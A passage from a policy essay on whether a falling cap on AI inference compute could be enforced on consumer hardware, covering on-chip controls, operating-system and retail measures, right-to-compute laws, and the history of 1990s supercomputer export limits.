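The machines are also much harder to detect, because neither a gaming card nor a phone uses enough electricity to stand out on a household's bill. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A gaming card that draws 450 watts around the clock uses about 11 kilowatt-hours a day, and a phone that draws 10 watts uses about a quarter of one.

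Governments can't easily stop people from using machines they already own. Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, expects 193 million desktop graphics cards to be in use at the end of 2030 (*Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Those cards will have no controls for enforcing a cap unless manufacturers start building them in very soon.

When the cap reaches ordinary computers, operations are still easy to count, but the count no longer measures AI work alone. Data-centre chips like the H100 do little besides AI, whereas a gaming card also renders games, edits video and runs engineering software. As the cap keeps falling, it covers cheaper cards within months.

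### How many machines

The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* add up to roughly 8 million AI chips for 2024 across NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of these estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the figures for Amazon are the least certain.

The research firm IDC counted 1.26 billion smartphones shipped in 2025 (BizTechReports, *Worldwide Smartphone Market Grows 2.3% in Q4 2025*, 2026) and 284.7 million PCs (reprinted in IT-Online). Gartner (2026) put PC shipments that year at more than 270 million. Shipments of desktop graphics cards rose 28% to 44.28 million, according to Jon Peddie Research figures in Gadget Review's *Nvidia Claims 94% of Desktop GPU Sales*.

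| Product | Shipped in a year | For every AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips for data centres (2024) | about 8 million | 1 |
| Desktop graphics cards (2025) | 44 million | 5 or 6 |
| PCs (2025) | 285 million | 36 |
| Smartphones (2025) | 1.26 billion | about 160 |

Phone makers ship 8 million phones in less than two and a half days. The ratios of phones to AI chips are somewhat too high for 2025, because sales of AI chips have grown. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists fourth-quarter shipments with the combined computing power of about 4.5 million H100s. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so that was probably around two million chips in one quarter. Even if chip makers had sold 10 million AI chips that year, there would have been 126 phones for each one.

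AI chips and phones are closer when measured by speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold up to early 2026 are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 8 bits. The phones sold in 2025 total nearly 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s if each is rated at 3 × 10^13, although a phone running a chat model uses only about 1% of its rating. A regulator who went by ratings would count one year's phones as more computing power than all those AI chips.

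The phone and PC markets are shrinking because memory is scarce. IDC (2026) expects phone shipments to fall 13.9% this year, to 1.09 billion, the steepest drop on record, and *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%* (Ubrani and Reith, 2026) forecasts a similar fall for PCs. This makes regulation harder, because people who put off buying a new phone keep one without enforcement features.

### Controls inside the chip

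A rule could apply at several points between the factory and the user. Applying it at the chip would require the fewest companies to cooperate, namely the chip's designers and whoever issues the permissions.

Aguirre describes several controls that rely on a secret key inside each chip. The chip signs messages with this key so that a "governor", by default the seller, can verify which chip sent them. With metering, the governor grants a certain amount of computing, and the chip stops when it runs out unless the governor grants more. A list of permitted connections lets a chip exchange data only with specific other chips, which limits the size of a cluster. A speed limit keeps a model below a set rate. Several governments could share the governor's power by requiring, for example, signatures from three out of five of them.

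Related features already exist. Most phones install only approved system software, and Apple can lock a stolen iPhone remotely. Intel sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later, and Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that record how many operations it performs.

Aguirre suggests connection lists as one way to enforce a speed limit. They would work while the cap equals the combined speed of thousands of chips, but not once it reaches ordinary machines. When a single chip is faster than the cap, isolating it no longer enforces the limit, and only a control on the chip's own arithmetic can.

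Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. The ratings apply to AI chips in data centres. The last column of this table covers how the same mechanisms would work on a machine someone owns at home.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | On a home machine |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | The machine uses too little power to stand out |
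| Recognising AI work from its pattern | Deployable where the operator cooperates | Needs software that watches what the owner runs |
| Checking the chip's location | Near-term, in software | Reveals where the owner is and says nothing about speed |
| Counting operations in the chip | Needs research | Counts games and video as well as AI |
| Off-switch that needs a renewed licence | Needs research | Can disable the owner's whole graphics card |
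| Connection limits built into the chip | Speculative | No effect once one chip exceeds the cap |

The circuits could be small. One design that Ansari describes puts 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with its own usage allowance, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another scheme, a chip whose licence expires would drop to 1% of its normal speed. Time is the greater problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started on the day the cap took effect, the controls would be common in data centres after five and a half to eight years. Sixfold yearly cuts would bring the cap down to gaming cards and phones within the same period, so chip makers would have to build the controls into consumer chips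 almost from the start, long before the law applied to home computers or phones.

Owners could also tamper with the chips in their own computers. The security features in today's AI chips protect cloud customers from one another, but they don't protect a chip from someone who has physical access to it. Ansari suggests a more modest standard for international agreements, borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which tampering only has to leave evidence that an inspector can find. That works when inspectors visit a few hundred data centres, but they would have no right to open people's home computers to look for the evidence.

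A metering system would also need to tell AI from other software. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, using signals such as power draw and network traffic, but researchers haven't tested them systematically against people trying to evade them. Errors would matter far more in homes. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the desktop graphics cards sold in 2025, 2.2 million owners would come under false suspicion. If the regulator stopped trying to tell AI from other work and lowered the allowance until it caught small models, this would "significantly disrupt" many harmless uses by universities and businesses, according to research that Ansari cites.

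### Operating systems, app stores and download sites

An operating system could do the checking instead. Phones are the easiest case, because Apple and Google control the software on nearly all of them. Apple could refuse apps that run a model above a certain speed, or iOS could slow down any app that uses the phone's AI processor too heavily. Either company would have to monitor which apps run models and how much arithmetic they do. The basic tools exist, since both companies review the apps in their stores and both operating systems slow the processor when a phone gets too hot.

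On PCs, Microsoft and Apple could build similar checks into Windows and macOS, but nobody controls Linux, the free operating system that many people who run models at home prefer. The popular programs for running models, such as llama.cpp, are also free for anyone to copy and change. People who objected to a rule that relied on PC operating systems could therefore avoid it, unless the law also banned computers that let their owners choose the software.

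*Beyond Training*, Ansari's second survey, rates 20 ways to govern AI while it runs, but Ansari says the ratings don't cover consumer hardware. Fifteen of the 20 rest on technology that commercial services already use, including token counts for each request, verified accounts, limits on each customer's rate of use and off-switches. The evidence comes from four large providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. These controls all depend on requests passing through a company's servers, and a local model sends none, so the survey can make regulating everyday machines look easier than it is. The survey also considers four kinds of people who might defeat a control: the developer, the company that runs the model, the end user, and someone who modifies it. A person running an open-weight model on a gaming card can fill the last three roles at once.

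ARM, whose processor designs run most phones, has developed a protected area for its chips, which is one of the few technologies that the hardware survey considers for small devices. Ansari thinks it could help monitor models on phones and similar devices. But the survey also reports that researchers keep finding flaws in earlier protected areas on such devices, and warns against assuming that what is secure in a data centre will be secure on a small device.

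Public resistance has already stopped one attempt to check content on people's own phones. In August 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photos on iPhones with a database of known child-abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could make Apple search for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Limiting the speed of chatbots would probably have much less public support than stopping child abuse does.

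Regulators could also impose controls through the sites that distribute open-weight models. Hugging Face in the United States and Alibaba's ModelScope in China host a large share of these models, so a regulator would need only a few companies to cooperate. The sites could record who downloads what, and Hugging Face already lets developers require users to have an account and accept a licence. But the sites can't tell how fast a user's computer is, so they could restrict which models people download but not how fast those models run. They also couldn't control files that people already have, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, as Ansari notes in a hardware survey.

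### Shops and owners

Shops could ask for identification and record each sale. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists tracking sales of consumer computing hardware among proposed measures for halting AI development. American chip makers already do something like this for AI chips. Alexander reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration required them to verify the identity of certain customers, and of those customers' own customers, as part of a policy on sales to China.

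Alexander's comparison with Xanax is useful because US pharmacies record each buyer's purchases in a database that doctors in the state can consult. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds the system very annoying for doctors and patients, with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but he doesn't think it has made the country a dystopia. A register of graphics cards could work similarly. But unlike pills, the cards last for years, so the register would go out of date with every second-hand sale unless private sellers also had to report it, as they do with cars.

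A register also shows only who owns a machine. To find out whether the owner exceeds a speed cap, a regulator would need either a control in the machine or access to the home. As far as the proposals report, no country already requires people to register ordinary computers or submit them to inspection.

Ansari notes that infrared cameras can find undeclared data centres by their heat. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to point such a camera at a house, after officers had used one to look for a marijuana grower's lamps. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city's collection of detailed data from household electricity meters was also a search. It allowed the practice because the city used the data to run its grid, but warned that it might decide differently if the purpose were law enforcement. American courts have therefore already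 restricted the use of the two cheapest ways to find hidden data centres on homes.

Plan A would limit production instead of regulating owners. It calculates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could link together in secret. If consumer hardware production were heading for about twice its present level, Plan A would tax it, ration it through tradable permits, or have makers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. The redesign would be of limited use for an inference cap, because a chip that can't train a model may still run one very well.

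### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has tried to make gaming cards worse at one kind of work while leaving them good at the rest. In early 2021, gamers struggled to find cards while people bought them up to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant earning new coins by solving mathematical puzzles. That February, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and do it at about half speed. In May, it extended the limit to newly made versions of several faster cards.

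Mining programs recovered much of the lost speed during 2021 and all of it by May 2022. The shortage of graphics cards eased that year for other reasons, and in September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining.

The conditions were unusually favourable to the limiter. NVIDIA designed the chip, wrote the software that controls it, wanted the limit to work, and had to recognise only one well-known calculation. AI models vary much more, and their matrix arithmetic is similar to that used in graphics. On the other hand, miners had more to gain than most people who run a chatbot at home, and breaking the limit was legal. A law with penalties would deter some people, but once one person has written a program to remove a limit, everyone else can still download it.

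### Export rules for gaming cards

The United States already restricts some gaming cards because of their speed, but only for sale abroad. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, tightened its rules on AI chips for China. The rules use total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A 16-bit operation therefore counts four times as much as a 4-bit one, so the rules don't have to choose a number format. The main threshold was 4,800, equal to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits. NVIDIA's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, exceeded it with a score of about 5,300.

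A cap that started at 10^20 FLOP/s and fell sixfold a year would reach the threshold in the export rules after about seven years. Some gaming cards already exceed that threshold, but the rules restrict only what exporters can sell, not what owners can do with their cards.

NVIDIA responded by making slower cards for China. The RTX 4090 D, released in December 2023, had 11% fewer processing cores than the international version and scored just under the threshold. Its successor, the RTX 5090 D, had as many cores as the international version but 29% less advertised AI speed. In April 2025 the US government also began to restrict chips by the speed of their memory, and that August NVIDIA released another Chinese version with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a slower connection to it. Since memory usually limits how fast a home computer can run a model, the memory cuts probably affected local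 AI more than the cut in arithmetic speed did.

These cards show that a maker will design a consumer product to run just below a legal speed limit, and can do it within months. If the limit fell sixfold every year, NVIDIA would have to cut each new card to a sixth of the last one's AI speed. Gamers would soon notice, because modern games use the same circuits to sharpen their images.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined how far gaming cards could replace the data-centre chips that China can't buy. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much and offered three to six times as much theoretical speed for the money, but the study estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. Chinese workshops were already rebuilding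 gaming cards with better memory. A determined buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years, and stricter enforcement would cut that number to about a third.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it judged such a stockpile by whether it could reproduce GPT-4 or train GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Its point about definitions still applies. Under the 2023 rules, a fast gaming card could qualify for an exception to the licence requirement because its maker didn't design or market it for data centres. IAPS advised BIS to keep this distinction for the time being, because chip designers can work around almost any technical definition and nobody had proposed a better one. The distinction wouldn't suit an inference cap, which is supposed to apply to any machine that reaches a given computing speed. Exempting cards because they are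 sold for gaming would defeat the cap's purpose.

### The right to compute

Some American legislators have already moved to prevent such rules. Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in April 2025, allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights. The act lists some qualifying interests, such as preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and it requires a risk management policy for AI-controlled critical infrastructure. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, introduced similar measures in 2025.

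A falling cap would have trouble passing Montana's test. A cap on rated speed would cover people who only play games, so it would hardly be narrowly tailored. A cap on speed in use would be better targeted, but enforcing it would mean monitoring what people do on their computers. The state could argue that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but it would still have to show that capping the particular machine was necessary.

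The act binds Montana's state and local governments, and a valid federal law or treaty would override it. It could still keep state police and agencies from helping a federal regulator, which would matter much more for a rule covering computers in homes than for one covering a few dozen data centres.

Other objections concern who would hold the controls. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 opinion article, links such controls to the dispute over devices that manufacturers lock against their owners, and to the "right to repair" movement that opposes those locks. Ansari adds that chips that can be switched off remotely give great power to the few countries that make them, above all the United States, and that authoritarian governments could abuse such tools at home. Aguirre grants in a footnote that, within a country, his plan looks a lot like nationalising computation, which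 he thinks is much safer than nationalising the most powerful AI. That judgement is easier to accept if "computation" means a few giant data centres than if it includes every phone.

People with powerful computers at home worry that a rule covering only data-centre hardware in 2026 would cover their machines a few years later. Some build those machines from old server parts, which get cheaper as companies replace them. Some would accept limits if the threshold always stayed well above what a person can run from an ordinary wall socket, but a falling cap would not stay there.

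A MIRI staff member who helped write the institute's draft treaty has argued in an online discussion that a ban on top consumer graphics cards would be tolerable, but that a ban on consumer laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. MIRI would rather avoid the choice by stopping the research that makes small machines dangerous, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bars research that endangers verification. A falling cap would reach laptops about eight months after top gaming cards if it were cut sixfold each year, and about a year after them if it were cut threefold.

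### Could home monitoring ever be justified?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn white balls, which are mostly beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation is organised very differently from ours. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would use it, and ordinary policing would catch them too late.

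Bostrom describes four possible responses: slow down dangerous technologies, reduce the number of people who would use them to destroy, police everyone so closely that the state can intervene before an attack, and create effective global government. He doubts that the first two would be enough in general. To show what extreme policing could mean, he imagines a device with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. A computer would check the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of the world's yearly output. He doesn't recommend introducing it now, and he warns that a tyrant could use such a system to stay in power indefinitely. He argues only that near-total surveillance might be better than the alternative if one person at home could destroy a city.

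Monitoring computers would be much milder than this, so a smaller danger might justify it. But justifying it would still require evidence that a home computer can enable a catastrophe, that monitoring would prevent it, and that no less intrusive measure would. Showing that a machine exceeds a falling speed limit would not establish any of these. Local models still do poorly on long tasks without human help, although a large open-weight model has already produced working attacks on a browser.

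Alexander denies that rules on chips bring any new surveillance. He points out that banks already record what people buy and report suspicious payments, and that OpenAI staff have debated whether to report a user's conversations to the police. A critic can accept this and still object, because those systems monitor people who deal with a company. People who run a model at home have chosen not to, and some run it at home for that reason.

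A falling cap also fits Bostrom's reasoning badly, because home computers may match today's best AI systems four or five years before the cap applies to them. A government that accepted his argument would want to monitor those computers during those years. If the capability turned out to be harmless, his argument would give no reason to monitor them even once the cap applied.

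## Letting the limit loosen, and the record of supercomputer export controls

A government that decides against controls on private computers can let the limit loosen. It could raise the limit, stop lowering it while software keeps improving, exempt consumer products, or keep it in law without checking whether anyone obeys. The United States did each of these at some point with an earlier limit on computing speed, which applied to computer exports.

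### What each kind of loosening allows

If the cap stays at 10^20 FLOP/s while software improves, the systems under it become more capable every year. Their effective computing, meaning the speed they would have needed on the first day to do the same work, is multiplied by the efficiency factor g each year, or by g^5 over five years.

| Yearly efficiency factor | Growth in effective computing | Speed now needed for work that once took the whole cap | The same in H100s |
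|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 243 times | 4.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s | about 410 |
| 6 | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s | about 13 |
| 10 | 100,000 times | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |

At g = 6, a system that once needed 100,000 H100s needs 13, and an operator at the cap can run nearly 7,800 such systems at once.

A fixed cap would still hold back the largest operators. Suppose the largest system starts at the cap and, without a law, would grow as fast as the world's computing capacity, which Epoch AI found had risen 2.6-fold in a year. If software also became six times more efficient each year, the system's effective computing would grow more than 900,000-fold in five years without the cap. With the cap it would grow 7,776-fold, all from better software, because the operator could not add hardware.

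Raising the cap adds to that. If an agency raised it 30% a year to keep the same distance from ordinary machines, effective computing at the cap would grow about 29,000-fold in five years.

If consumer products were exempt, the cap could ban slow data-centre chips while allowing much faster gaming cards. Suppose the cap falls sixfold a year but doesn't apply to anything sold mainly to consumers. After eight years the cap is about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the newest top gaming card is 55 times as fast. A hospital would break the law by running one slow data-centre chip, while anyone with a gaming card could run the same model much faster, so companies would soon buy the exempt cards.

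A cap that nobody enforces limits only those who choose to obey it, who would mostly be large firms with auditors and reputations to protect.

### How the export limit rose

During the Cold War the United States required licences for nearly all computer sales to communist countries. The personal computer made that impractical, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) recount in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the US government. Factories in many countries were making millions of small machines, with too many sellers to watch. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling the first of these machines, including IBM's PC-XT. It then had to decide which computers were still fast enough to control.

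At first the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced it with a speed limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a machine's MTOPS from its hardware specifications with a formula called composite theoretical performance, which adjusted for the length of the numbers it processed. A current phone's rated speed is more than 100,000 times that limit, although the two measures count operations differently.

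Office machines reached the limit within two years. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, in February 1993, an employee complained to him that the company's products now counted as supercomputers. His administration proposed a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The disputed cases were in Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the general limit up to 1994, and from 1996 it gives the speed above which a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed an individual licence. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a history by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) for the Congressional Research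 Service.

| Year of change | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1991 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The limit rose by a factor of about 1.9 a year on average, and the last five increases came within thirty months. Military buyers in Tier 3 had a lower limit (2,000 MTOPS in 1996) until the government dropped the distinction in August 2000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times as fast as the machines that the 1991 rule treated as supercomputers.

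### Laptops and a PlayStation in 1999

In 1997 Congress made the limit harder to raise. A new law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president could raise that level only by sending Congress a written justification and then waiting six months.

By the summer of 1999, consumer machines were about to pass 2,000 MTOPS. At a White House briefing, John Podesta, Clinton's chief of staff, told reporters that by the autumn people would be able to order a laptop that fast by mail for a few thousand dollars (*Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley*, 1999). Single chips already on sale exceeded the separate limit for processors, 1,200 MTOPS. Daley showed the reporters a PlayStation games console, due in shops for the holidays, and said it would also need controls unless the rules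 changed. Podesta estimated that keeping the old limits would cost American companies nearly $4 billion in sales over four years.

The administration raised the limits and declared that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were uncontrollable. It also conceded, in a White House fact sheet issued the same day, *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), that security agencies had found "no definitive line" separating militarily useful speeds from harmless ones. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, told reporters that engineers had designed the stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine. A country with a slower computer could run it for longer.

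A reporter asked what the limits meant if speeds considered too dangerous one year kept becoming acceptable the next. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, replied that the government regularly consulted its allies and that some wanted even higher limits.

Computer makers wanted the limit to rise automatically with the speed of common machines. Hamre said the Pentagon had opposed this because it thought people should judge each change, and he proposed a review every six months. He also said he couldn't check what buyers did with ordinary computers, because an inspector can follow up the sale of ten machines a month but not a hundred thousand.

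### Clusters, evasion and a new measure

The limit applied to single machines, but engineers had learned to link cheap computers into fast clusters. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence. That was two and a half times the limit Clinton had announced in August. GAO's examples included a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

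Some buyers also got around the licences. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and agreed to move them to a commercial centre after two years of negotiations. A Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute in 1997, and China returned it. In January 2002 American officials were behind on about 700 inspections of exported computers, and some of those computers were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

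On 10 January 2001 the government announced its sixth increase in the limit since 1993. At a White House (2001) briefing, Rudy DeLeon, who had succeeded Hamre, said "computer hardware controls are no longer effective". The Pentagon had looked for another way to control hardware and found none that worked, so it planned to focus on restricting military software. Clinton supported ending the hardware controls, but the 1997 law obliged him to keep them.

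GAO criticized how presidents justified raising the limit. Their reports to Congress mainly covered which machines were widely available and included little about what foreign armies could do with them. When George W. Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected that countries of concern could now buy computers they had found difficult to build themselves. So the old limit was probably still hindering some countries, even though clusters had made it less effective.

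In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit arithmetic and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector supercomputers and 0.3 for other machines. A vector machine applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, which suits weapons research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips had become good at for video and sound. This overstated the chips' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or 2.5 × 10^12 64-bit FLOP/s for an ordinary cluster. Officials set it there partly because China already had clusters on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

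The increases continued after the formula changed. The countries that coordinate these controls agreed to raise the new limit in 2009, 2011 and 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security recorded the first agreement, and the other two are recorded in the Federal Register, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). A single H100 does 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 64 bits, which even at the formula's lower weight is 27 times the 2006 limit for a whole computer.

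The 2006 solution would not work for an inference cap. AI models run mainly on short numbers, so a formula that excluded short numbers would miss most of the computing the cap is supposed to limit.

### A test for whether a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to set the limit by a repeatable method instead of waiting for the computer industry to complain. They reasoned that export controls could work only if some dangerous use required a fast computer, some hostile country was capable of that use, and the computer could be controlled. From these conditions they derived a lower and an upper bound on the limit.

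The lower bound is the speed of the fastest machine that is too common to control. Whether a machine can be controlled depends on how many exist, how small they are, how many firms make and sell them, and how easily an owner can add processors. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a new model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch. If a hostile country already had faster machines from another source, their speed became the lower bound. Setting a limit below the lower bound burdens honest sellers without keeping any more machines from anyone else.

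To find the upper bound, they asked weapons designers and military engineers for the slowest computer on which each job was still worth doing. They ignored jobs that fell below the lower bound, because nobody could prevent those any longer. The least demanding remaining job set the upper bound, because a higher limit would have left computers fast enough for that job uncontrolled.

In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, including weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. Officials could therefore set a limit between the lower bound and these uses, but not for long. The study forecast that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000.

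The room for control shrinks as common machines get faster and as better algorithms tend to reduce the computing that a fixed task needs. Once common machines are fast enough for the task, it is beyond control, and officials must either find a more demanding task to protect or give up. Goodman and colleagues had already judged simple nuclear weapons and much code-breaking to be beyond control, and they recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

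The lower bound is partly a matter of judgement. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the study for lacking evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. A follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become difficult to name a use that was extremely dangerous, within a hostile country's abilities, and dependent on a computer whose export could still be controlled.

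In practice, officials raised the limit whenever the lower bound rose and paid much less attention to the upper bound. In May 2000 GAO testified to Congress that the government had never clearly explained which security interests each speed limit protected (*Export Controls*, 2000).

### Applying the test to an inference cap

The lower bound for an inference cap is the speed of machines that millions of people own, and the upper bound is the speed that the targeted capability needs. The cap can work only while the capability needs more speed than those machines have. If the cap starts at the speed the capability needs and falls with it, it can no longer work from the meeting date, when the two speeds become equal.

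Gaming cards are a reasonable lower bound, because shops sell tens of millions a year and don't know what buyers do with them. The table compares the rated speed of a top card, 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, with the speeds that different kinds of AI use need. The dates are based on g = 6 and h = 1.3.

| What the cap is meant to prevent | Speed needed today (FLOP/s) | Room above a gaming card | Room runs out |
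|---|---|---|---|
| Work like o3's at its normal settings | Already runs on the card | None | Already |
| A million trillion-parameter sessions on one project | 2 × 10^19 | 50,000 times | 5.3 years |
| o3's heaviest puzzle-solving at human speed | 10^20 | 250,000 times | 6.1 years |

The cap can therefore restrict very large or very fast systems for some years, but it can't restrict capabilities that a good home computer already has.

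Clusters shorten these periods, as they did in the 1990s. If a buyer can collect 100 gaming cards unnoticed, the lower bound is 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the room in the last row lasts 3.8 years instead of 6.1. A hundred cards in a warehouse could not easily train a large model, but they could run many cooperating agents.

The option Hamre described, running slower machines for longer, is a bigger problem for a speed limit. Goodman and colleagues found that a deadline often determines how fast a computer a task needs. A ship has seconds to detect a missile, and a broken code may be worthless after a day. But someone planning an attack can often wait. At its full rated speed, a top gaming card would need 29 days to do the computing that o3 probably spent on one puzzle. Work without a deadline therefore has no real minimum speed that a cap could be set below.

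The test also suggests a sensible way to loosen a cap. An agency could lower the cap as software improved until it reached the lower bound, then keep it level with the fastest common machine. At g = 6, the cap would fall for six years, to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and then rise by 30% a year. By the tenth year, it would be about 3,300 times the speed needed for the original capability. The agency would have stopped trying to restrict that capability and would be using the cap only against larger systems.

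### Where the comparison breaks down

The MTOPS limit only rose. Goodman and colleagues described how better algorithms made old computers more useful, but no official proposed lowering the limit for that reason. An inference cap would fall three- to tenfold a year, so it would reach ordinary computers much sooner than a fixed limit would.

The six-month wait that Congress imposed in the 1990s made export controls stricter, because computers grew faster and the unchanged limit covered more of them. Delay in lowering an inference cap would have the opposite effect. Better software would let operators do more under the old number, so the rule could loosen even if nobody decided to loosen it.

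The export rules restricted sales to foreigners but let Americans own and use any computer, so the main opponents at home were manufacturers. Owners would also oppose an inference cap on home machines, which would probably increase the pressure to loosen it. Manufacturers argued in the 1990s that foreign firms would take the lost sales. But that argument would be weaker against a cap that the United States, China and the other chip-making countries all applied at home.

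Computing speed is also more closely tied to danger in AI than it was in weapons development. A country with a supercomputer still needed factories and test data to build modern weapons, and Hamre noted that some countries had built nuclear weapons without supercomputers. In AI, more computing directly makes a system more capable or lets its operator run more copies. A government would therefore have better reason to defend an inference cap than it had to defend the MTOPS limit, and would risk more by raising it.

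### The case for accepting a looser limit

The main argument for accepting a looser limit is that the largest systems would stay capped while ordinary people kept their computers. The leaders would also keep a head start, which they could use to prepare defences.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) analyse that head start in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. When training a model of a given ability takes less computing, more people can afford to train one, which they call the access effect. Everyone, including those with the most computing, can also train a better model with what they already have, which they call the performance effect. Large investors therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and others follow later. Pilz and colleagues want the leaders to use that time to test their models for dangers and share what they learn,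 and governments to prepare defences before the capability is common.

A cap that falls on schedule would erode this lead. If gaming cards improve 30% a year, a system at a fixed cap would still be 67,000 times as fast as a top card after five years. If the cap fell sixfold a year, a system at the cap would be only nine times as fast. Defenders could run many capped systems side by side, but no single system would be far ahead of what an attacker could buy in a shop. A government might exempt its own defensive work, but it would then be running the kind of system the cap forbids.

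Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) give a broader reason to invest in defence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, money and political effort might do more good spent on faster security updates or better disease surveillance than on policing home computers.

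A limit can also be useful even if some people evade it. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that a country benefits when its adversaries get a technology later, at greater cost and with more uncertainty. Making an attack more expensive deters some attackers, even if it doesn't stop the most determined.

### When defence costs more than attack

MIRI replies that some attacks are easier than any defence against them. A head start helps only if defenders can do something useful with it. Someone who releases an engineered disease, for instance, needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and protect billions of people. A year's warning might not be enough, and the attacker could choose a different disease after seeing the defence.

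The head start may also be short. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card have matched the leading models' test scores after about a year, so a defence that takes five years to build could be ready too late.

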